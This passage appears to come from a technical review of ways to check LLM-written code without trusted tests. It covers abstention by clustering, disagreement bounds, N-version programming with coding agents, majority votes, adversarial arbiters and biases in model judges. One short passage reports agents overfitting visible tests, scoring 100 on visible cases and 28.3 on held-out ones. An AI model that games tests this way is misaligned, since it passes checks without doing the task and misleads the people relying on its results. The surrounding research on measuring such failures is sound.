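Clustering can also cause the opposite error, where the system declines to answer even though the programs are correct. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. A model that writes test inputs may include a negative n, which the task doesn't cover. One correct program raises an error, another returns 0, and a third calls itself until it crashes. The system puts the three programs in separate clusters, even though they behave identically on every valid input.

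Their system, CodeRefuser, has a model write 64 programs and 64 test cases per task. It first drops tests on which too many programs crash, then tests on which the outputs vary too much. Programs that agree on the remaining tests form clusters. CodeRefuser learns its cut-offs, including the minimum cluster size, from tasks with trusted tests.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP with four older open models. They counted a refusal as right if three random programs from the model would all be wrong more than 20% of the time, which happens when fewer than about 42% of its programs are correct. Precision is the share of refusals that were right.

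| Precision of refusals, using cluster size | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, HumanEval | 60.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval | 44.4% | 73.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| WizardCoder-33B, HumanEval | 48.0% | 61.4% |
| Average of the four models, MBPP | 58.1% | 66.0% |

Across both benchmarks, the filter added about 11 points on average. The paper's headline gain of 26.5 points is larger because it compares the complete system with the best rival method. To keep the risk of a failed task within the same limit on MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeRefuser had to refuse about 30% of tasks, while a method based on the probability the model assigned to its own text had to refuse more than 80%.

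Like VALTEST, the filter can discard valid but difficult inputs, because these produce varied outputs too. In the leap-year example, a strict filter could drop 1900 and 2000, the only inputs that separate the programs. Qwen2.5-Coder's results on HumanEval suggest that something like this happens. Precision rose by 29 points, but the paper's combined scores imply that the share of hopeless tasks CodeRefuser refused fell from about 55% to about 43%.

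Cut-offs learned on one benchmark also worked less well on the other for some models. When Zhou and colleagues chose cut-offs on MBPP and tested them on HumanEval, precision fell from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder but rose for WizardCoder.

### Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement

For tasks with one right output per input, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned disagreement into a bound on the error rate. Let E be the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong output, and I the chance that two of its programs give different outputs. They can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so

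I ≤ 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. The ten leap-year programs form 45 pairs, and in 27 of those pairs the two programs behave differently. That is a disagreement rate of 60%, so at least 30% of the programs must be wrong. In fact, 40% are. If all ten had agreed, the disagreement rate would be zero, and the bound would allow any error rate from 0% to 100%.

Valentin and colleagues measured how often disagreement reveals errors, using 16 models and ten programs per task. Among tasks where a model wrote at least one wrong program, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the share by eight points. The study found no false alarms, though correct programs could disagree if a task has several right outputs or an input is invalid.

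On the remaining third of the tasks, the programs agreed despite the errors. Agreement was still somewhat informative, because the average error rate on tasks without any disagreement was well below the overall average.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, October 2026) describes the same asymmetry from practice at EPAM Systems, a software company. It says that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and default choices, while disagreement is a strong reason to look more closely but doesn't prove there is an error.

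Grynets and colleagues give an example from an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent had accepted a translation that ran without errors but did the wrong thing. They discovered this only because they tried a second model to save money, and its translation behaved differently. It was the first such error they found, and a single case doesn't show how many errors a second model would catch. They settle such disagreements by running the original code on a real Oracle database, which gives a trusted answer that a new program would not have.

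Shashank's study includes a small measurement of how often agents are wrong when they disagree and when they agree. Two Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents separately translated the requirements for four chip designs into formal rules. All 45 of their disagreements involved a real error, which is almost guaranteed because two different rules can't both match the one Shashank took as correct. The 11 agreements are more informative. Nine were right, and in the two that were wrong, the agents had misread the same ambiguous sentence about how a circuit should take turns serving its users.

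## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated: majority votes among programs

Clustering assumes that wrong programs fail in different ways. Engineers made the same assumption long before language models, when they used N-version programming to protect aircraft and railway signals from software bugs. In this method, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them return. A vote among three programs goes wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails on a share p of inputs and the failures are independent, this happens on about 3p² of inputs. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would then produce a wrong majority about three times in a million.

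*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and then ran on a million more. The average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and six programs never failed. If failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

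Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate to roughly one-seventeenth that of a single program. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that three-program votes failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, or about 40 per million. If the 27 programs had failed independently, the votes would have averaged about one failure per million.

### 69 programs from coding agents

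In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in June with coding agents in place of the students. They used five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each tool and model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for 69 attempts in total. The agents received the 1986 specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing decimal numbers with limited precision. The instructions did not suggest an algorithm.

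The program checks 15 conditions on the radar points, such as whether three of them fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results into 241 yes-or-no values, one of which is the decision to launch. Ron and colleagues wrote a reference program in Python, checked it with 82 tests of its own, and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 values differed from the reference program's.

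As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random cases to enter the main experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program to run, five crashed immediately and four returned a wrong output. All six Cursor programs passed, as did 13 of 15 from Claude Code, 11 of 15 from Codex, 10 of 18 from OpenCode and 8 of 15 from Gemini. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the agents had no chance to fix a program that failed, so these pass rates probably understate what the agents could do.

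### What 200 random cases missed

Ron and colleagues ran the 48 accepted programs on the same million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed. Of the other 21, two failed on fewer than 100 inputs, 18 on between 100 and 1,000, and one on 10,469.

So 44% of the accepted programs were false passes. Of the programs that ran without crashing, 25 were faulty, and the 200 cases exposed only four of them (16%).

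Most of the faulty programs failed on exactly 419 inputs in a million. By the formula for rare faults, 200 random cases have about an 8% chance of exposing such a program, and a 99% chance would take about 11,000 cases. The program with 10,469 failures passed the 200-case screen by luck, since that many cases would expose a program like it 88% of the time.

Running 11,000 cases would have been cheap here, but only because the reference program supplies the right answers.

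### Counting the failures that coincide

To test for independence, Ron and colleagues used the same statistic as Knight and Leveson. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the failure rates of the N programs, each measured over T inputs. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum over all programs of that program's failure rate times the chance that every other program succeeds. The chance that two or more fail is what remains:

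P_m = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Over T inputs, this predicts an average of μ = T × P_m coincident failures, with a standard deviation of σ = √(T × P_m × (1 − P_m)). If K is the number that actually occurred, the statistic is

z = (K − μ) / σ

For the 48 programs, μ is 115.4 and σ is about 10.7. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, so z is 29.2. A z above 2.6 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The formula treats K as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when failures are very rare, but The Shape of Code notes that z is far too large here for that to matter.

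| Programs | Number accepted | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.4 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

The comparison for all 48 programs makes the correlation look weaker than it is. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often fail alongside others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Without it, about 30 would be expected, but at least 419 of the observed coincidences would remain.

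Ron and colleagues also calculated φ, the correlation between two programs' failures. It equals 1 if the two fail on exactly the same inputs and is near 0 if their failures are unrelated. It is undefined if either program never fails, so they could calculate it for only 210 of the 1,128 pairs. φ was 1 for 121 of those 210 pairs. The share was 65% for pairs from the same agent tool, and 55% both for pairs from different tools and for pairs in different languages. Changing the tool or the language therefore did little to make the failures different.

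One arrangement of failures reproduces all the published totals. Eighteen of the 21 faulty programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of those programs fail on no other inputs, while the other two, including the one with 10,469 failures, each also fail on inputs where no other program does. Two more programs share ten failures, and the last one fails alone on about 435 inputs.

### A circle that is too large

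The 419 inputs expose a geometry mistake that many of the programs made when checking two of the 15 conditions. One condition is met when the radar data contain three points, a set number of places apart in the list, that cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. The other adds a requirement of the same kind. These programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they should have found the smallest circle that contains them.

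When all of a triangle's angles are below 90 degrees, the smallest circle containing its corners is the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the two circles are very different. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't.

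Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake in a Pascal program that passed the 200 cases. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the allowed circle. This test is sensible, and the flat triangle passes it. The program then compares the circumcircle's radius with the limit and gets the wrong answer.

The mistake rarely changes the output because the condition is true if any suitable group of three points meets it. With up to 100 points there are many such groups, and a wrong verdict on one changes nothing if another meets the condition. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this error masking and shows that it also makes failures coincide. A wrong intermediate value affects the output only on inputs where nothing else hides it, and those tend to be the same inputs for every program, even if the programs contain different mistakes.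 Bishop suggests that the missile problem, which is full of such conditions, could be close to a worst case. Failures in other software may therefore be less correlated, although the 2026 programs that failed together mostly shared one mistake.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the coincident failures to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for a smaller group of errors, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro compared angles by a different but mathematically equivalent method. The supplied comparison function rounds, so the two methods disagree in very close cases, and the specification doesn't settle which to use. The specification also requires checking whether the points fit inside a circle, and using the circumcircle is a wrong way to check. Clearer wording could prevent the angle errors but might not prevent the circle mistake.

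The students had made similar mistakes. Some tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program.

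### Why separate authors don't make failures independent

Programs can fail on the same input without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some of the students' coincident failures to logical errors with no obvious connection. Certain inputs were hard to handle, and different programs failed on them for different reasons.

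A theory from the same period shows why this is enough to break independence. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two people who never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The prediction would be right only if every input were equally hard.

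In an invented example, one input in 100 is hard, and a new program has a 10% chance of failing on it. Every program handles the other inputs correctly. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead they fail together on one in 10,000, 100 times as often, even though neither author influenced the other.

Bishop describes a refinement of the theory in which the two programs come from different development processes. If inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In principle, this is a reason to mix models, provided they find different inputs hard.

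### Voting removed the outliers and kept the shared fault

The 48 accepted programs can form 17,296 groups of three. Ron and colleagues evaluated every group on the million inputs, counting a failure whenever at least two of the three programs were wrong.

| Failures on a million inputs | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Never failed | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
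| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The paper concludes that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. Its results support this, but more weakly than they first appear to. Of the 11,844 triples that never failed, 10,296 could not have failed because they contained at most one faulty program. Of the 7,000 triples with two or three faulty programs, 5,452 failed on some input.

Much of the fall in the average comes from a single program, whose 10,469 failures are 56% of all the failures of single programs. Leaving it out would lower the average from 387 to 173. Voting lowers the average to 131 because no other program shares most of its failures, so the other two programs in a triple outvote it.

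Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. Of the 48 programs, 18 (37.5%) have it. A vote fails because of it when at least two of the three programs have it, which is true of 5,406 triples, or 31%. Each of these triples fails on all 419 inputs. If a share q of programs has the same fault, the chance that it wins a vote of three is about q²(3 − 2q), which is well below q only when q is small. When q is 10%, the chance is 2.8%. At 50%, voting makes no difference, and above that it makes the fault more common.

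Adding programs to the vote reduces failures only slowly. In 27% of the possible groups of five from the same 48 programs, a majority would have the circle mistake. A vote among all 48 would never have failed on these inputs, because at most 18 programs were wrong together. But few teams would pay for 48 programs to protect against a fault they could fix once they knew about it.

Voting cut the failure rate of the students' programs by a factor of about 17 and that of the agents' programs by a factor of three. At most eight of the 27 student programs failed on the same input, and that happened only twice, while 18 of the agents' 48 programs failed together on each of the 419 inputs. The agents' programs were better on average, but their mistakes were more alike. Bishop reports that voting cut the failure rate by a factor of four in a NASA experiment with 20 programs for aircraft navigation,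 where several teams had misunderstood the specification in the same way.

Better testing can improve a majority vote more than adding programs does. In a later flight-control experiment that Bishop describes, seven of 12 programs had no known faults after one acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second. Any three of the 12 then included at least two with no known faults. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, all 11 accepted Codex programs ran without failure, so any one of them did as well as the best triple. The researchers could tell this only because they had a reference program.

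Each combination of tool, model and language wrote just one program, so a repeat could well produce a different outlier or a different number of programs with the circle mistake. The results also all come from one specification, which has been public for 40 years.

### Votes on 224 contest problems

A much larger study followed in July 2026. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The prompts either made a plain request, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem. The models were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder.

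They started with 1,651 problems and removed those that nearly all existing programs solved or failed, since these reveal little about patterns of failure. They also removed problems with short solutions and six that accept several right answers. GPT-5 mini wrote inputs for new tests, and human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

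Like Knight and Leveson, they first screened the programs with basic tests, in this case three. This removed 40.8% of the programs. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% passed the screen but failed a later test. About a third of the programs that passed the screen were therefore false passes.

Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs on how correlated their failures were. Suppose one program fails two of ten tests and another fails three. If the failures were unrelated, the two programs would share 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6 failures on average. If the second program also fails both tests that the first fails, they share two. The score is the difference, 1.4, divided by the standard deviation of the number shared by chance, 0.61, which gives 2.3. A score of zero means that the programs share as many failures as expected by chance.

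The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues take the increase to mean that failures are more alike on difficult inputs, but part or all of it may come from the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so the maximum is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20. The score also treats all tests in a group as equally hard. If one is harder than the others, programs will fail it together and the score will rise, as the theory of difficult inputs predicts.

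### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes among three and five programs. They define reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a vote, passes every test. The average was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with a third of the screened programs failing something, so the two numbers probably rest on different averages or tests.)

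A gain of 0.03 could mean that the programs fail together, or that they were already so good that voting had little to add. To separate these, Nogueira and colleagues calculate redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability the vote would have if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

The measure is 1 if the vote does as well as it would if the programs failed independently, 0 if it does no better than its average member, and negative if it does worse. For a vote of five, it was 0.44. The vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, and the rounded figures imply that independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95.

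They also compared votes whose members had the same model, language or type of prompt with votes that mixed them.

| Members of the vote | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
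| Different types of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made by far the largest difference, and all twelve models benefited more from other models than from further copies of themselves. Changing the language helped a little. Asking for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference, and the resulting programs were correct slightly less often.

Raw reliability makes single-model votes look better than mixed ones, at 0.94 against 0.91 for five-program votes. This is because strong models had more programs left after the screen and so contributed more of the single-model votes. Effectiveness corrects for this by comparing each vote with the programs in it.

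Effectiveness varied widely around the average, depending on the models. Five-program votes that combined GPT-OSS-120B with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, had an effectiveness of 0.69. Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, both weak models, had a negative effectiveness with five programs, so adding programs made the results worse.

No combination beat the best single model. Votes between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B reached a reliability of 0.97, the best of any pair, but GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.98 alone. A team that could tell which model was strongest would therefore have done better to use it alone. Voting is more useful to a team that can't tell, because it protects against picking a bad model, just as it mainly protected against picking a bad program in the agents' missile experiment.

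### The same mistake in different disguises

To see why the failures overlapped, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, many programs used a loop to count what a single formula could calculate, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four of the models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them. In another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory in the wrong place.

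Other programs failed on different tests for the same reason. One problem asks whether values on a grid are connected, and 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of them decided from totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. Their rules differed slightly, so they failed on different inputs. A vote can hide some of these errors, because it needs only a correct majority on each input. But the approach is still wrong, and all the rules may fail together on a new input.

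Comparing the text of programs is an even weaker way to vote. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled programs from ten open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Together the models could solve up to 83% more problems than the best single model. Choosing the candidates most similar to the rest favoured popular wrong answers, which they call the "popularity trap". Choosing candidates that differed from one another achieved up to 95% of what was possible. But their method may submit several programs per problem and succeeds if one is correct, so it is closer to pass@k than to a vote that must return one answer.

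Some N-version systems avoid the question of shared misreadings by starting from an existing program. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite 30 functions from C libraries, and a formal checker kept only the 234 versions it could prove equivalent to the original. Running several of them together guards against compiler bugs, because the compiler may translate one version wrongly and another correctly. But if the original function has the circle mistake, every proven version has it too.

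### Raising an alarm instead of taking a vote

A majority vote overrules the minority even when the minority is right. On the 419 inputs with the circle mistake, a triple with two faulty programs and one correct one returns the wrong answer, although its members disagree. If the system had treated any disagreement as an alarm, it would have caught the error. It would have missed errors only in the 816 triples (5% of the total) whose three members were all wrong on the same input, whereas 32% of triples fail under a majority vote.

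Two programs are enough to signal an error, because their outputs can be compared. Only 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs (14%) ever failed on the same input. In the other 86%, whenever one program was wrong, the other was right, so their outputs differed. A pair therefore misses errors less often than a majority vote of three programs gives a wrong answer, and it requires one fewer program.

Knight and Leveson describe two systems of the 1980s that worked this way. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected them if their outputs stayed too far apart. The aircraft could then land safely using backup procedures. On the Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Most software has no safe fallback like a red signal, so when programs disagree, a person or another model has to work out which one is right.

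## AdverMCTS: an arbiter called in when programs disagree

*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that deliberately looks for disagreements between programs and has a language model arbitrate each one. Each case the arbiter settles becomes a test for the programs the system writes afterwards.

AdverMCTS is meant to catch programs that pass the visible tests of a contest problem but fail the hidden ones. Any system optimised against visible tests may satisfy them without solving the task. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, one agent modified by DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the held-out ones. Tests that an agent writes for itself give little protection. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a project in stages. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the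 code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when they failed.

Li and colleagues measured how much weak visible tests reduce the share of problems solved. A search with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 43.4% of their problems from the APPS benchmark when guided by at most five visible tests, and 55.3% when guided by the full hidden suite. On the TACO benchmark, the results were 31.0% and 43.7%.

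### How a disagreement becomes a test

The part of the system that writes programs is the solver. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go-playing programs, to explore different lines of reasoning. Each branch of the tree adds one step to a plan for solving the problem. The solver repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + 4P√N / (1 + n)

Q is the estimated value of the branch, based on how well its programs have done. P is the probability the model assigns to that step, N is the number of visits to the parent, and n is the number of visits to the branch. The second term favours branches the solver has rarely tried. At the end of a branch, the model writes a complete program, which enters a shared pool only if it passes all the visible tests and all the tests the arbiter has settled so far.

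Once the pool holds two programs, an attacker searches for inputs on which their outputs differ. It has its own search tree, whose branches are testing strategies, such as trying the smallest allowed input. The model reads the programs in the pool and writes a batch of inputs for the chosen strategy. The system runs every program on these inputs and keeps the input that best separates the programs.

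The arbiter is the same model with a different prompt. It gets the task, the visible tests, the disputed input and the programs' outputs, but not their code. It works through the task for that input and names the correct output, or discards the input as invalid or ambiguous. If it names an output, the system adds the input and output to the test suite. The system also subtracts 0.1 from the value of the branches that led to the programs the arbiter ruled against, so the solver is less likely to return to them.

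When the search ends, the system ranks all the programs by the share of visible tests they pass and breaks ties by the share of settled tests. A program that fails a settled test therefore drops in the ranking but can still come first. The system solved 49.7% of the APPS problems with this final ranking and 46.0% with the penalties alone.

### An example worked by hand

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any non-empty run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The visible tests are [1, 2, 3], with the answer 6, and [4, −5, 2], with the answer 4. Programs A, B and C pass both. A is correct, but B and C start with a best sum of zero and replace it only when they find a larger one, so they return 0 for any list with only negative numbers.

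The attacker tries negative numbers and writes two inputs, [2, −1, 3] and [−3, −1, −2]. All three programs return 4 for the first, so it doesn't help tell them apart. For the second, A returns −1 while B and C return 0. The arbiter reads that the run can't be empty, so it picks −1 as the correct output. The system adds this test to the suite and penalises the reasoning behind B and C. If the solver later writes a program D with the same mistake, D passes the visible tests but fails the new one, so it isn't added to the pool.

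A majority vote would have chosen 0. The arbiter could also wrongly choose 0, in which case A would rank below B and C, and new correct programs could not enter the pool. If A had also started from zero, all three programs would have returned 0, and the system would never have called the arbiter.

The attacker might also try an empty list, which the task doesn't allow. Program A might crash and program B return 0, but neither is at fault, so the arbiter should discard the input. The arbiter prompt that Li and colleagues publish asks which output is correct and has no explicit option for an invalid input, so the model has to point out the problem without being asked.

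### What the settled tests caught

Li and colleagues measured how well the settled tests separate good programs from bad ones by applying them to programs that had all passed the visible tests. The settled tests caught 165 of the 291 programs that failed the hidden tests (56.7%) and wrongly penalised 16.1% of the correct programs. Precision was 79%. These figures imply that about 44 of the 209 penalised programs were correct, out of roughly 273 correct programs in all.

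Slightly more than half of the programs in this pool were therefore wrong. Precision depends on that share, so the high precision is weaker evidence that disagreement reliably signals error than Li and colleagues take it to be. If only 10% of the programs were wrong and the two error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 28%, and nearly three in four penalties would fall on correct programs. These mistaken penalties would do less harm than mistaken rejections by a gate, because a penalty only lowers a program's rank.

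The tests missed 126 wrong programs. Some may have shared their error with every other program in the pool, leaving no disagreement for the attacker to find. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to separate programs that already pass the visible tests.

### The arbiter against a majority vote

Li and colleagues also ran the system with a majority vote in place of the arbiter, using the most common output in the pool as the expected one. On TACO, they checked the resulting tests against trusted solutions.

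| Who decides the expected output (Qwen3-4B) | Valid tests, TACO | APPS problems solved | TACO problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (search with visible tests only) | none generated | 43.4% | 31.0% |
| Majority vote | 37.9% | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| Arbiter | 79.9% | 49.7% | 37.3% |

The system did about as well with no tests as with tests labelled by majority vote. Programs from one model often share mistakes, as the repeated Knight–Leveson experiment showed. The attacker makes voting harder still by passing on only inputs on which the programs disagree, which excludes the easy cases that every program gets right. The arbiter can also reject a bad input, while a vote has to give it some label. Part of the arbiter's advantage over the vote may come from this rather than from better judgment about outputs.

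Even with the arbiter, one test in five was wrong, and searching harder for disagreements made the tests worse. The share of the hardest APPS problems solved rose from 31% to 36% when the attacker explored two strategies per round instead of one, but with more than two the gains levelled off or reversed. Li and colleagues think that an attacker rewarded only for disagreement tends to choose borderline inputs, whose correct output is unclear.

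The attacker also needs to see the programs. When it worked from the task description alone, the share of APPS problems solved fell from 49.7% to 46.0%, and on TACO from 38.0% to 34.7%. (The 38.0% is for the same full system as the 37.3% in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Most of these results come from Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Li and colleagues report that the method also helped DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, but their detailed measurements of the arbiter come from the small ones. Each difficulty level has only 100 problems. With the 8-billion-parameter model, AdverMCTS solved 13 more problems than the best rival out of 300 on APPS and eight more out of 300 on TACO, so repeating the experiment could easily change the size of the gain.

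### How model judges go wrong

An arbiter is one kind of model judge, and *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the mistakes that such judges make. It tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and the judge had to pick the correct one without running any code. The answers were programs, repairs of a faulty program, or single tests made up of an input and an expected output. Strong models of early 2025 had written them, so many of the errors were subtle.

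| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't. Judging tests was the hardest task for most models, probably because the judge has only the problem statement to work from. An arbiter's task is easier because it compares several outputs for one input, and AdverMCTS lets it skip doubtful cases. That may be how a 4-billion-parameter model got 80% of its labels right.

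The order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, though it should make no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Qwen3-32B was more accurate on programs when the correct one came first, and on repairs when the correct one came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Small models like the one in AdverMCTS have the same problem. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested a Qwen3-4B judge on the same benchmark. It picked the correct program 67.5% of the time when that program came first and 75.4% when it came second. For tests, the figures were 58.4% and 71.1%.

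Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. When the prompt described the first program as a refined revision, accuracy rose to 76.7% if that program was correct and fell to 65.5% if it was wrong. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found order effects in judges that predict which code developers prefer. These effects produced a gap between two measures of accuracy of 8 to 24 points for general models and 10 to 45 points for models trained as judges.

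Because AdverMCTS shows its arbiter only the programs' outputs, confident comments in the code can't influence it, but the order of the outputs still might. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing judges with the order swapped. A system could run its arbiter in both orders on every disputed input and discard the cases where the answer changes, but this would require a second call for each input and lose some valid tests.

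Asking for a score instead of a choice doesn't avoid the problem. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each program from one to five, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. The judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of its own.

Errors also add up when a system has to choose among several programs. Jiang and colleagues gave the judge five programs per problem and counted a success only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs and in 42% when Gemini had written them itself.

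### Comparing two answers at a time

A tournament can reach the right result even if the judge makes some mistakes. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) groups programs by their outputs, as functional clustering does. The judge then compares every pair of groups and picks the one whose outputs suit the task better. Each group earns a point per win, and the group with the most points is selected. In the example above, the judge would only decide whether −1 or 0 is right, and it would make no difference that two programs returned 0.

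The judge next compares the programs inside the winning group and either declares them equivalent or proposes an input on which they differ. The system runs both programs on that input and, if their outputs differ, splits the group and holds another tournament. Running the programs catches a false claim that they differ, but doesn't show that the task allows the input.

If the judge never errs and at least one program is correct, the method always returns a correct program. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also derive lower bounds for a judge that sometimes errs. They assume that its answers are independent because each comes from a separate call to the model. But a misreading of the task will probably recur in every call, as it does in CodeT's tests.

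A tournament can't correct many of the judge's mistakes when there are few groups. Four groups play six matches for six points. If the judge wrongly decides one match against the correct group, that group has at most two points. The other three share at least four, so one of them has two or more, and the correct group can at best tie for first place. There must be at least five groups for the correct one to lose a match and still win outright.

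Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, as the judge. On HumanEval, it judged 87% of the output comparisons correctly for programs written by CodeLlama and 96% for those written by DeepSeek-Coder. When they replaced these comparisons with a majority vote, the share of problems solved fell by 24.6 percentage points on average. Each problem took an average of about 16 output comparisons and ten program comparisons.

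The method solved 81.4% of APPS problems with programs from Codex, compared with 50.2% for CodeT. This result looks better than it is because the scores leave out problems for which no program or every program was correct, and because the method had help from o1-mini, which is much stronger than the models that wrote the programs. CodeT had no such help. The method still improved results a lot when one model did everything. On LiveCodeBench, o1-mini's success rate rose from 66.7% with its first program to 95.8% when it chose among ten of its own.

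### Keeping both answers

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) postpones deciding which output is right. When two programs disagree on an input, the system writes a test for each output, although at least one of the tests must be wrong. It keeps a probability of being correct for every program and every test, and updates both as it runs the programs on the tests. Over ten rounds, a model rewrites the programs and the tests in turn. The system treats the worked examples in the problem description as certainly right, so it rules out any program that fails one.

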